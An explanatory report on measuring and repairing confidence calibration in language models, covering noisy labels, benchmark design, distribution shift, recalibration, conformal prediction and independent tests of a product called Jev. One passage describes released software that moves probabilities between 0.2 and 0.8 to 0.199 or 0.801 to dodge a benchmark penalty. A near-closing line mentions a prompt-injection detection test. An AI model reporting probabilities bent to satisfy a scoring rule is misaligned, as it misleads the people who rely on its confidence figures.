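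The grading rule can also decide which confidence score looks better. With the bare question, exact matching shifted the difference in ECE between the token score and the stated percentage by 0.181 on average, always in favour of the token score. This happened because exact matching lowered the measured accuracy, bringing it closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated percentages. In the guess slot, both scores were already too high, so the difference changed by only 0.005.

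Errors in the labels distort calibration even if the grading program works perfectly. Suppose a model is always right and always says 0.99, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 0.95, so it appears overconfident by four percentage points, when it is actually underconfident by one. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because 10,000 of them would reduce the standard error to 0.002 but leave the measured accuracy at about 0.95. The distortion is greatest for metrics that concentrate on confident errors. The model's calibrated size ratio should be 0, because it makes no errors, but the false labels raise it to 0.05/0.01 = 5.

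The pattern depends on the type of question. In free text, a faulty reference usually turns a right answer into an apparent error, while a wrong answer seldom matches the faulty reference by luck. If a share $e$ of the references is faulty, the measured accuracy is then about $a(1-e)$, where $a$ is the true accuracy, and the model looks overconfident at every level. On yes/no questions, a wrong label reverses the verdict in either direction, so the measured accuracy is

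$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a)$$

With 5% of labels wrong, an accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.23. The faulty labels pull both towards 0.5.

A test can't confirm an error rate below 1% if more than 1% of its labels are wrong. Rechecking the few high-confidence answers that were marked wrong takes little work. But if testers recheck only those, they miss wrong answers that were marked right, so their corrections can only lower the measured error rate.

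### Labels from a panel of models

Some benchmarks use language models to decide the right answers. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) introduces one of these, OpenDecisions, to test open alternatives to Jev. Its 2,352 questions ask for a choice between options, a yes or no, or a level on a scale. A program wrote and labelled 599 of them, Claude models wrote 1,443, and the other 310 are real user requests.

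Three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7-Flash, checked the last two groups without seeing the intended answers. A question written by Claude stayed in the set if all three models gave the intended answer, or if two did and the panel's average probability for that answer was at least 0.5. Real requests stayed only if all three models gave the same answer.

Three quarters of the labels thus depend on these models' judgments. If all three make the same mistake, the false answer becomes the reference, and a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked wrong. The panel also removed questions on which its members disagreed. Some were probably badly written, but others may have been ambiguous or difficult, and a well-calibrated model should be less confident on those. A good calibration result on the remaining questions may therefore be weak evidence of how the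 model handles doubtful cases.

One panel member, Qwen3.8-27B, also supplied target probabilities for training Geuter and colleagues' own models, which could give those models an advantage. The program that generated the benchmark's 599 coded questions also generated 28,442 training questions, using different random numbers. When the researchers left out those training questions, their largest model's score on OpenDecisions fell by 1.8 points out of 100.

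OpenDecisions ranks 14 public systems in nearly the same order as JevBench, a leaderboard for this kind of model (rank correlation 0.90). This is good evidence that the two tests measure similar things, but it can't show that the labels are correct, since both tests could reward the same mistakes.

### Questions whose probability can be calculated

Another solution is to ask questions where the right confidence is known. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces LifeEval, in which a model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached. It has to guess their age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US Social Security mortality tables. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$, it is

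$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $a$ is the age already reached and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving until then. Suppose the chances of dying at 100, 101 and 102 are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. A person who has reached 100 then dies at those ages with probabilities of 0.30, 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 and 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.182. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year covers all three ages, so the right confidence is their sum, about 0.73.

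Since the probability is known, a tester can see a calibration error in a single answer, without dozens of similar cases. In this example, a confidence of 0.99 is too high by 0.26. The tester can also change the difficulty by changing the margin and keep the rest of the question the same.

The study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. With a margin of one year, they were 34% confident on average, but the true probability was under 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident and the true probability was 92%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists also find this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

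The models varied widely around the average. The five that the study classed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 80%, and its overconfidence rose almost point for point as the questions got harder, which means its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

Some models may have memorized the mortality tables. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. These three models also had the lowest ECE. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of only 0.040 and its answers showed hardly any such signs, so memorization can't explain all the good results. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers used only answers without any signs of memorization.

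The "true" probabilities are estimates. The tables apply death rates from 2022 alone to a whole lifetime. A forecast for a young person that accounted for future improvements in medicine could be better and still score worse.

OpenDecisions also contains 129 code-generated questions with exact answer probabilities. Such a question might describe an urn with seven red balls and three blue ones and ask for the colour of the next ball drawn. The correct probability for red is 0.7, regardless of the answers a panel of models gives.

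However, questions about draws from an urn or a stranger's lifespan can't show whether a model knows which of its factual beliefs are wrong. The uncertainty in these questions is the same for everybody, and a short computer program could calculate it perfectly. A model could do the same and still give a false date for a battle with 0.99 confidence. A poor result is just as hard to interpret, since the model may be bad at statistics. These tests are best for checking whether a model can turn known chances into accurate numbers.

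### One score for accuracy and calibration

OpenDecisions combines everything into one number called Capability, the average of an Intelligence score and a Calibration score:

$$\text{Capability} = \frac{I + C}{2}$$

Intelligence is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100, with more weight on harder questions. Calibration is the average of one score for each question type. For questions with a list of options, only the hard ones count, and the score is

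$$100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{0.5}\right)$$

An ECE of 0.05 gives 90 points and an ECE of 0.5 gives none. Yes/no questions use the same formula, but with the probability of "yes". For scales, half the score comes from a measure that also depends on how far the predicted levels are from the right one.

Averaging Intelligence and Calibration into a single Capability score treats accuracy and calibration as interchangeable. On hard questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and always reports 0.25 gets an Intelligence of 0 and a Calibration of 100. A model that is always right but always reports 0.5 gets an Intelligence of 100 and a Calibration of 0. Both have a Capability of 50, although the first model's answers are useless and the second model would be perfect if it reported 1 instead of 0.5.

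In a milder case from the real results, the pretrained version of Gemma 4 12B scored only 14.0 on Intelligence, but its Calibration of 76.7 brought its Capability up to 45.3. The combined number also makes improvements hard to interpret. For Gemma 4 31B, temperature scaling raised Capability from 72.9 to 79.6 without changing which option the model preferred on any question. A reader who sees only Capability might think the model had become better at making decisions.

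The same adjustment lowered Capability on the exact-probability questions, from 76.3 to 52.5 on one group of 35 and from 72.9 to 69.6 on the other 94. The fitted temperatures were about 6 to 7. On a yes/no question, a temperature of 7.24 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.58, which is harmful if 0.90 was right. Part of the drop may have another cause, because flattening the probabilities also lowered the Intelligence score on questions with a scale. The group of 35 is also too small to give a precise figure. But a correction that improves the average score can lower scores on some kinds of questions without the total showing it.

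A scoring rule can encourage false probabilities. JevBench counts a yes/no answer as wrong if the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. OpenDecisions dropped this rule, but the software that Geuter and colleagues released with their models still moves every probability in that range to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. This avoids JevBench's penalty, but a model that correctly estimates a 0.55 chance of "yes" then reports 0.801.

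### Does confidence follow the meaning?

A good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should usually change when the answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measures this with three quantities. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, as long as the answer keeps its meaning. Stability is the same calculation for answers to a single prompt that differ only in wording. Sensitivity compares answers with different meanings. It is the average gap in confidence between the most common and the least common answer among ten samples, corrected for the variation among samples that share the most common answer.

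For example, if the answer is "technical" with a confidence of 0.8 in eight samples and "billing" with a confidence of 0.3 in two, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why calibration and AUROC can't replace these measures. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random difficulty and generated ten answers to each. One score was the chance of a right answer at that difficulty, so all ten answers to a question got the same score. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. It would help decide which questions to pass to a human, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

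They then tested ten real methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. The table shows six of them on SciQ, averaged over the models:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| p(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
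| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| p(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Most methods were robust and stable but not very sensitive. Low sensitivity is unavoidable for p(IK), because p(IK) is computed before the model answers. It is more worrying for stated confidence, where it agrees with Kim and Kang's finding that models assigned only slightly more confidence to right answers than to plausible wrong ones.

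The new measures have weaknesses too. Ignoring correctness makes them easier to compute, but it means that a score that gives the wrong answer 0.8 and the right one 0.3 counts as just as sensitive as one that does the reverse. A score even loses sensitivity when it correctly gives low confidence to two different wrong answers. The results also depend on how widely the scores are spread. Platt scaling left the AUROC of the sequence likelihood at 0.68 but cut its sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04, mostly because it squeezed the scores closer together, which also raised robustness and stability. The grading adds uncertainty because GPT-4o decided both which answers were right and which had the same meaning.

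A robustness figure applies only to the kinds of variation that were tested. Sequence likelihood had a robustness of 0.94 across ten prompts, but all ten asked for a short answer without explanation and varied only the wording of that instruction. Kim and Kang found that token scores changed enormously with the prompt, and that leaving this instruction out mattered most. The robustness test never left it out, so the two results need not conflict.

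### A calibration figure beside every result

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every research field that uses language models to report a calibration score next to its main metric. They propose that leaderboards add a column for it and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw, like missing training settings. They argue that developers improve what they measure, and that post-training will keep damaging calibration as long as hardly anyone reports it. Some fields already have tools that could supply confidence scores. Machine translation, for example, has programs that estimate the quality of a translation without a reference.

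For open-ended writing, such as a long report, researchers first have to agree on what counts as correct and what the confidence refers to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense don't think other tasks should wait for that agreement.

The proposal takes little work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, and even an imperfect figure could reveal a serious problem. But a column headed "ECE" would also encourage readers to compare numbers produced with different prompts and graders. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which kind of confidence they tested. Kim and Kang's results suggest that this isn't enough. Their checklist also includes the full prompt, the exact text that was scored, the way token probabilities were combined, the grading rule, the ECE estimator and confidence intervals.

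The two papers also differ on AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment than calibration, while Kim and Kang want every ECE reported with a ranking metric. Reporting both is safer for a leaderboard, because a confidence score that is the same for every answer can still have an ECE of zero.

Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that benchmarks penalize confident errors more than abstentions, a reform that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard as compatible with their own. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. With the penalty, the main score would reward caution. The model wouldn't need to report a confidence number, which avoids many of the measurement problems, but the benchmark would test only whether the model abstains at the right point for one particular penalty. A model could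 pass that test and still report 0.99 for answers that are right 80% of the time.

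## Why can a calibrated score fail on new data, and how should that be tested?

Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, so a score that is calibrated for one company may not be for another. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the example of two companies that use the same spam filter but receive different mixes of email, and concludes that a vendor can't guarantee calibration on data it has never seen. A claim that a score is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the population of cases it applies to.

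### A changed base rate

The base rate is the share of positive cases, such as spam, in a population. Suppose half the cases are positive and a score is calibrated, so that 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 are positive. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with score $s$ is positive:

$$\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid s)}{P(\text{neg}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid\text{pos})}{P(s\mid\text{neg})}\times\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}$$

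If a score is calibrated on a population where half the cases are positive, a case scored 0.9 has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 of being positive. Because positive and negative cases are equally common, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as common among the positives as among the negatives. If that ratio stays the same in a population where only 5% of cases are positive, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47, so a case scored 0.9 has a 0.32 probability of being positive.

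Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 45% of positive cases and 5% of negative cases get a score of 0.9. If half of 2,000 cases are positive, 450 positives and 50 negatives get that score, so 90% of the cases with that score are positive. If the base rate is 5% instead, 45 positives and 95 negatives get that score, so only 32% of them are positive.

If the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected probability is

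$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

The correction assumes that the features of each class stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but their symptoms are the same as before. The assumption would fail if news of the outbreak also brought in people with much milder symptoms.

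With several options, the correction multiplies each probability by that option's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can change the answer. In the Stripe example, the probabilities were 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. Suppose they were calibrated on data where 60% of messages were technical and 20% were about billing, but at one company 20% are technical and 60% are about billing. Billing then gets 0.63 and technical 0.37.

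A company that doesn't know its base rate can estimate it without labels, under the same assumption. Suppose a filter flags 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and it flags 23% of the new cases. The base rate is then (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 5%. Small samples can give impossible results. If the filter flagged every new case, for example, the formula would give 133%. Sipka and colleagues propose a remedy for this problem.

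### Shifts without a simple correction

Researchers call a change in base rates label shift or prior shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists it alongside covariate shift, concept shift and a remainder of other kinds:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How common each class is | The features of each class | A disease outbreak |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of each label for a given input | More hard questions |
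| Concept shift | The chance of each label for a given input | Often the mix of inputs | The billing team takes over Stripe accounts |

A score can lose its calibration under covariate shift, when the mix of questions changes but no single question becomes harder. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.8 to its answers on both easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. The score is calibrated if there are three easy questions for every hard one, because 80% of the answers are then right. If the new data has three hard questions for every easy one, only 60% are right, and the score of 0.8 is too high.

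Importance weighting can correct this by giving each old example a weight equal to how common its kind is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old data. Here the weights are 1/3 for easy questions and 3 for hard ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show that with exact weights, the expected loss on the weighted old data equals the expected loss on the new data. But the old data must contain every kind of case that occurs in the new data, so weighting arithmetic problems cannot show how well a model answers questions about French law.

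Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data using only unlabelled cases. Suppose the same unlabelled cases could come from either of two worlds, one where the model gets 25% of them right and one where it gets 75% right. Any method must give the same score in both worlds because the unlabelled data are identical, so in at least one of them the score will be off by at least 25 percentage points.

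A change of subject, language or difficulty usually mixes several of these shifts. Among answers that GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). Such a gap can arise because the questions are harder in one language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) controls for this by using the same questions in every language, and still finds that option probabilities become less reliable outside English.

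A change in question difficulty can make a calibrated score fail because of the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* mentions an explanation from research on people. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier.

Treating "the answer is right" as the positive class in the base-rate formula can't fix this. The formula works only if wrong answers have the same spread of scores on hard questions as on easy ones, and a new subject may bring many more wrong answers with a score of 0.99.

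### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each score $s$ with a new score $g(s)$, using a function fitted on labelled examples. For a single score, temperature scaling and Platt scaling are

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(s) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ is the logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma$ turns it back into a probability. Fitting usually sets $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to minimize the logarithmic loss on the examples.

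Temperature scaling has one adjustable number and can only make scores more or less extreme. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and can't move any other score across 0.5, so it can't turn 0.9 into 0.32, as the base-rate example requires. Platt scaling can, with $a = 1$ and $b = \ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$. These values make it the Bayes correction written in another form.

Guo and colleagues point out that when a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling never changes which one gets the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. It also can't lower that probability below $1/K$ for $K$ options, even if the model does worse than random guessing.

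Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the function that minimizes

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s)\le f(s') \text{ whenever } s \le s'$$

Suppose equally many answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 50%, 70%, 60% and 80% of them, respectively, are right. Accuracy falls between the 0.7 and 0.8 groups, so isotonic regression merges them and returns 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.80. Isotonic regression can correct a score that is wrong only near 0.99, while Platt scaling would also change the other scores. But with few examples, isotonic regression will fit the noise in them.

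Simple recalibration methods often work better than complex ones. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image classifier on new images from the same source as its training data. Its ECE was 0.165 before recalibration, 0.050 after isotonic regression and 0.013 after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which had to fit over 10,000 parameters, raised it to 0.255.

None of these functions adds information about which individual answers are wrong if the score is its only input, because answers with the same original score will also get the same new score. Isotonic regression can even lose information by giving the same new score to answers whose original scores differed.

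Temperature scaling of a whole distribution is a partial exception, because it also uses the probabilities of the other options. With $T = 2$, the top probability of the distribution 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 falls to 0.46, while that of 0.55, 0.45, 0 falls only to 0.53, so the second answer now has the higher score. But two answers with the same distribution always get the same new score.

### Conformal prediction

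Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a corrected probability. It guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however badly calibrated the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard procedure. It starts with $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training and measures how badly the model did on each, for instance as 1 minus the probability of the right answer. The threshold $\hat q$ is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when these numbers are sorted from lowest to highest, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. For a new case $x$, the prediction set is

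$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y\mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th value. If that value is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the Stripe message, the set would contain technical (0.840) and billing (0.159) but not sales.

The proof assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. If there are no ties, the new case's value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but cases from a new subject or language generally aren't exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

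Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes. If 80% of the questions are easy and the sets contain the right answer for 98% of those, they can reach 90% overall while containing the right answer for only 58% of the hard questions.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models under twelve combinations of settings, changing only the temperature and the quantization (the number of bits used to store each weight). On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, with a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to find the threshold. When the settings differed, the sets contained the right answer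 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% for the worst combination.

Temperature is probably the main cause, since nine of the eleven mismatched combinations had a different temperature. For the same model and Stripe message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.965 for technical and 0.035 for billing. Billing is then below the old cut-off of 0.15 and drops out of the set. The effect was smaller on the other three datasets, and on commonsense questions the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%. Using the largest threshold found for any of the twelve combinations met the target again in nearly all cases but made the sets larger.

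*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for changes of subject by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, the method's sets of candidate answers contained the right answer more reliably than those from standard conformal prediction. But a model can still make different errors on similar questions.

### How well does calibration transfer?

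Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, after replacing some of its input categories at random. The table gives the ECE across the altered versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

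| Data | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 images, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet images, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but much less when the distortion was strong. On the advertising data, it was worse than no adjustment. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. These networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and artificial blur isn't much like a change of subject, so the pattern matters more now than the exact figures.

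Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge another model's answers by giving the probability that each is right. They used eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, trivia, summaries and programming. For each pair of tasks, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one and tested it on 24 from the other. The table shows the 448 combinations for their eight main judges, all small models. The last column gives the share in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

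| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling with base-rate correction | One other task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | The seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
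| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than a larger set from another task. The base-rate correction, which estimated the new accuracy from unlabelled scores, made results worse in about half the cases. It had worked in simulations where only the base rate changed, so a change of task evidently alters more than the base rate. Importance weighting made no difference, because the texts of two tasks differed so much that a classifier could usually tell them apart perfectly.

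With only eight tasks, the percentages are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the 9% runs from 0% to 24%. The judges' scores were also poor to begin with. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before correction, and the best method lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from giving every answer a score of 0.5. Most of the benefit of temperature scaling may have come from pulling useless scores towards 0.5.

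Better judges benefited less from corrections fitted on another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best original scores. Such a correction worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.052.

### Confidence training on unfamiliar subjects

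Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Damani and colleagues did this with a method called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, examines how well RLCR and four similar methods work on new subjects. All five share the weakness that Yaldiz and colleagues found in GRPO. The model rarely states low confidence, so training has few low-confidence responses to reinforce. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

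The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target still equals the share of correct responses, 0.6. The researchers then select the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model sees low confidence as often as high. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

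All the training questions were mathematical. The table gives averages over eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects, mainly factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other subjects: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
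| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

Training on mathematics clearly helped on other subjects too, where CalibSFT improved all five reinforcement learning methods. But when CalibSFT was combined with RLCR, the ECE was still twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. On those other subjects, RLCR alone had a worse Brier score than stating 50% confidence every time, and the combination was only slightly better than stating 50%.

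CalibSFT on its own cut the ECE on other subjects almost in half, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to state lower confidence, which suited subjects where it got fewer than half the questions right. However, its confidence scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the ECE alone would not have shown.

Other work from 2026 also found that transfer is partial. *CALIBER* (2026) trained confidence on mathematics and found improvements on science and trivia questions, though calibration there remained imperfect. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found poor transfer in both directions between mathematics and factual questions. The distance between subjects seems to matter. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), corrections transferred fairly well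 between TriviaQA and SciQ but less well to or from PopQA, another set of factual questions. Signals read from a model's activations have the same problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no reliable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, much as p(IK) and the trained confidence of Yax and colleagues became less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

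### A test procedure

Suppose a company wants to use a model's confidence score to decide which support messages to answer automatically. These steps would test whether the score is good enough.

1. Fix the whole system before the test. That includes the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the quantization, the formula for the score and the rule for marking answers. As the experiment by Doula and Mühlhäuser showed, a setting that seems unrelated to confidence can invalidate the result.

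2. Hold out single messages and also whole families of tasks. The company could set aside some messages from every topic, plus all messages about refunds. The first group shows how the score does on more of the same, and the second how it does on something new. Messages from one email thread belong on the same side of the split. Any recalibration, including the choice of method, should use only the remaining data.

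3. Check whether the model saw the test questions in training. Contamination can raise accuracy a lot: in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a model's training data raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. It can also make bad calibration look good. A model that always reports 0.9, knows half the test answers by heart and gets 80% of the rest right will seem perfectly calibrated, but will be overconfident on new questions. One check, used in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), compares each published question with a paraphrase. A model that has only memorized the original will do worse on the paraphrase. Recent private messages are safer still.

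4. Choose the sample size beforehand, starting from the smallest error that would matter. To show that fewer than 1% of high-confidence answers are wrong, the company needs about 300 such answers without a single error. It shouldn't stop early because the results look good.

5. Report results for each group as well as the total. Topic, language and difficulty are obvious choices, and the company should name the groups before it sees the results. Each group whose score will trigger automatic replies needs enough labelled messages of its own.

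6. Compare the score with two simple alternatives. One is a constant equal to the accuracy on the data used for fitting, and the other is the raw output probability. A score with a worse Brier score than the constant isn't fit for use as a probability, although its ranking may still be useful. A score that doesn't beat the raw probability has gained nothing from the extra training or recalibration. This does happen. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

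7. Examine confident errors separately. The company could set a limit of 0.95 in advance, count the wrong answers above it and read every one, checking first that the label is correct. It should also report how many answers are above the limit. Recalibration can remove all confident errors by lowering every score, but then no message would qualify for an automatic reply.

8. Repeat the test after every model update and whenever the messages change. A confidence score sometimes survives an update. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to judge answers at one stage of another model's training and used it at other stages, where its ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12. It worked less consistently on later versions of a model trained with RLCR. A fixed set of old messages will show what the update changed, and a fresh labelled sample will show whether the score still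 suits the messages that customers now send.

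## What did independent tests of Jev, a model sold as calibrated, find?

TypeSafe AI released Jev on 14 September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each option the customer supplies, so anyone who has examples with known answers can check its calibration directly. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promised "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer. Almeida attributes them to a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the model's architecture.

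The launch post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking. A model that is right 60% of the time at 0.99 confidence and 40% of the time at 0.90 meets that description, but is overconfident by 39 and 50 percentage points.

The evidence in the post has a similar gap. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that TypeSafe used the predictions of the largest and most expensive outside models as its reference probabilities and showed no calibration metrics. Agreement with larger models is evidence of calibration only if those models are calibrated. If they give 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, a model that copies them perfectly will be overconfident by 15 percentage points on those answers.

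### The University of Bonn benchmark

Deußer and colleagues sent 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets to version 1.13.0 of Jev, for less than $10. The datasets cover sentiment, customer requests, exam questions, content moderation and reading comprehension in 122 languages, among other things. The researchers wrote one request template per dataset, froze it before the test and gave Jev no examples to learn from.

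On 22 datasets that required choosing one option from a list, Jev's ECE was 0.028 over all 279,925 answers and averaged 0.061 per dataset. The median was also 0.028, so a few datasets with high ECEs raised the average. The highest were 0.279 on a set of emotion labels and 0.165 on logical inference in African languages. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its ECE was usually highest where its accuracy was lowest (rank correlation −0.83). Some of the apparent overconfidence on the emotion set may come from bad labels, since the dataset's makers derived them from hashtags.

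On eight datasets with a single yes/no question per request, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, while the true share of "yes" answers was 0.518. This small error matters when a fixed threshold decides the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev caught only half of the prompt injections (texts that try to hijack a chatbot) in a set of 116 examples, although its AUROC there was 0.982.

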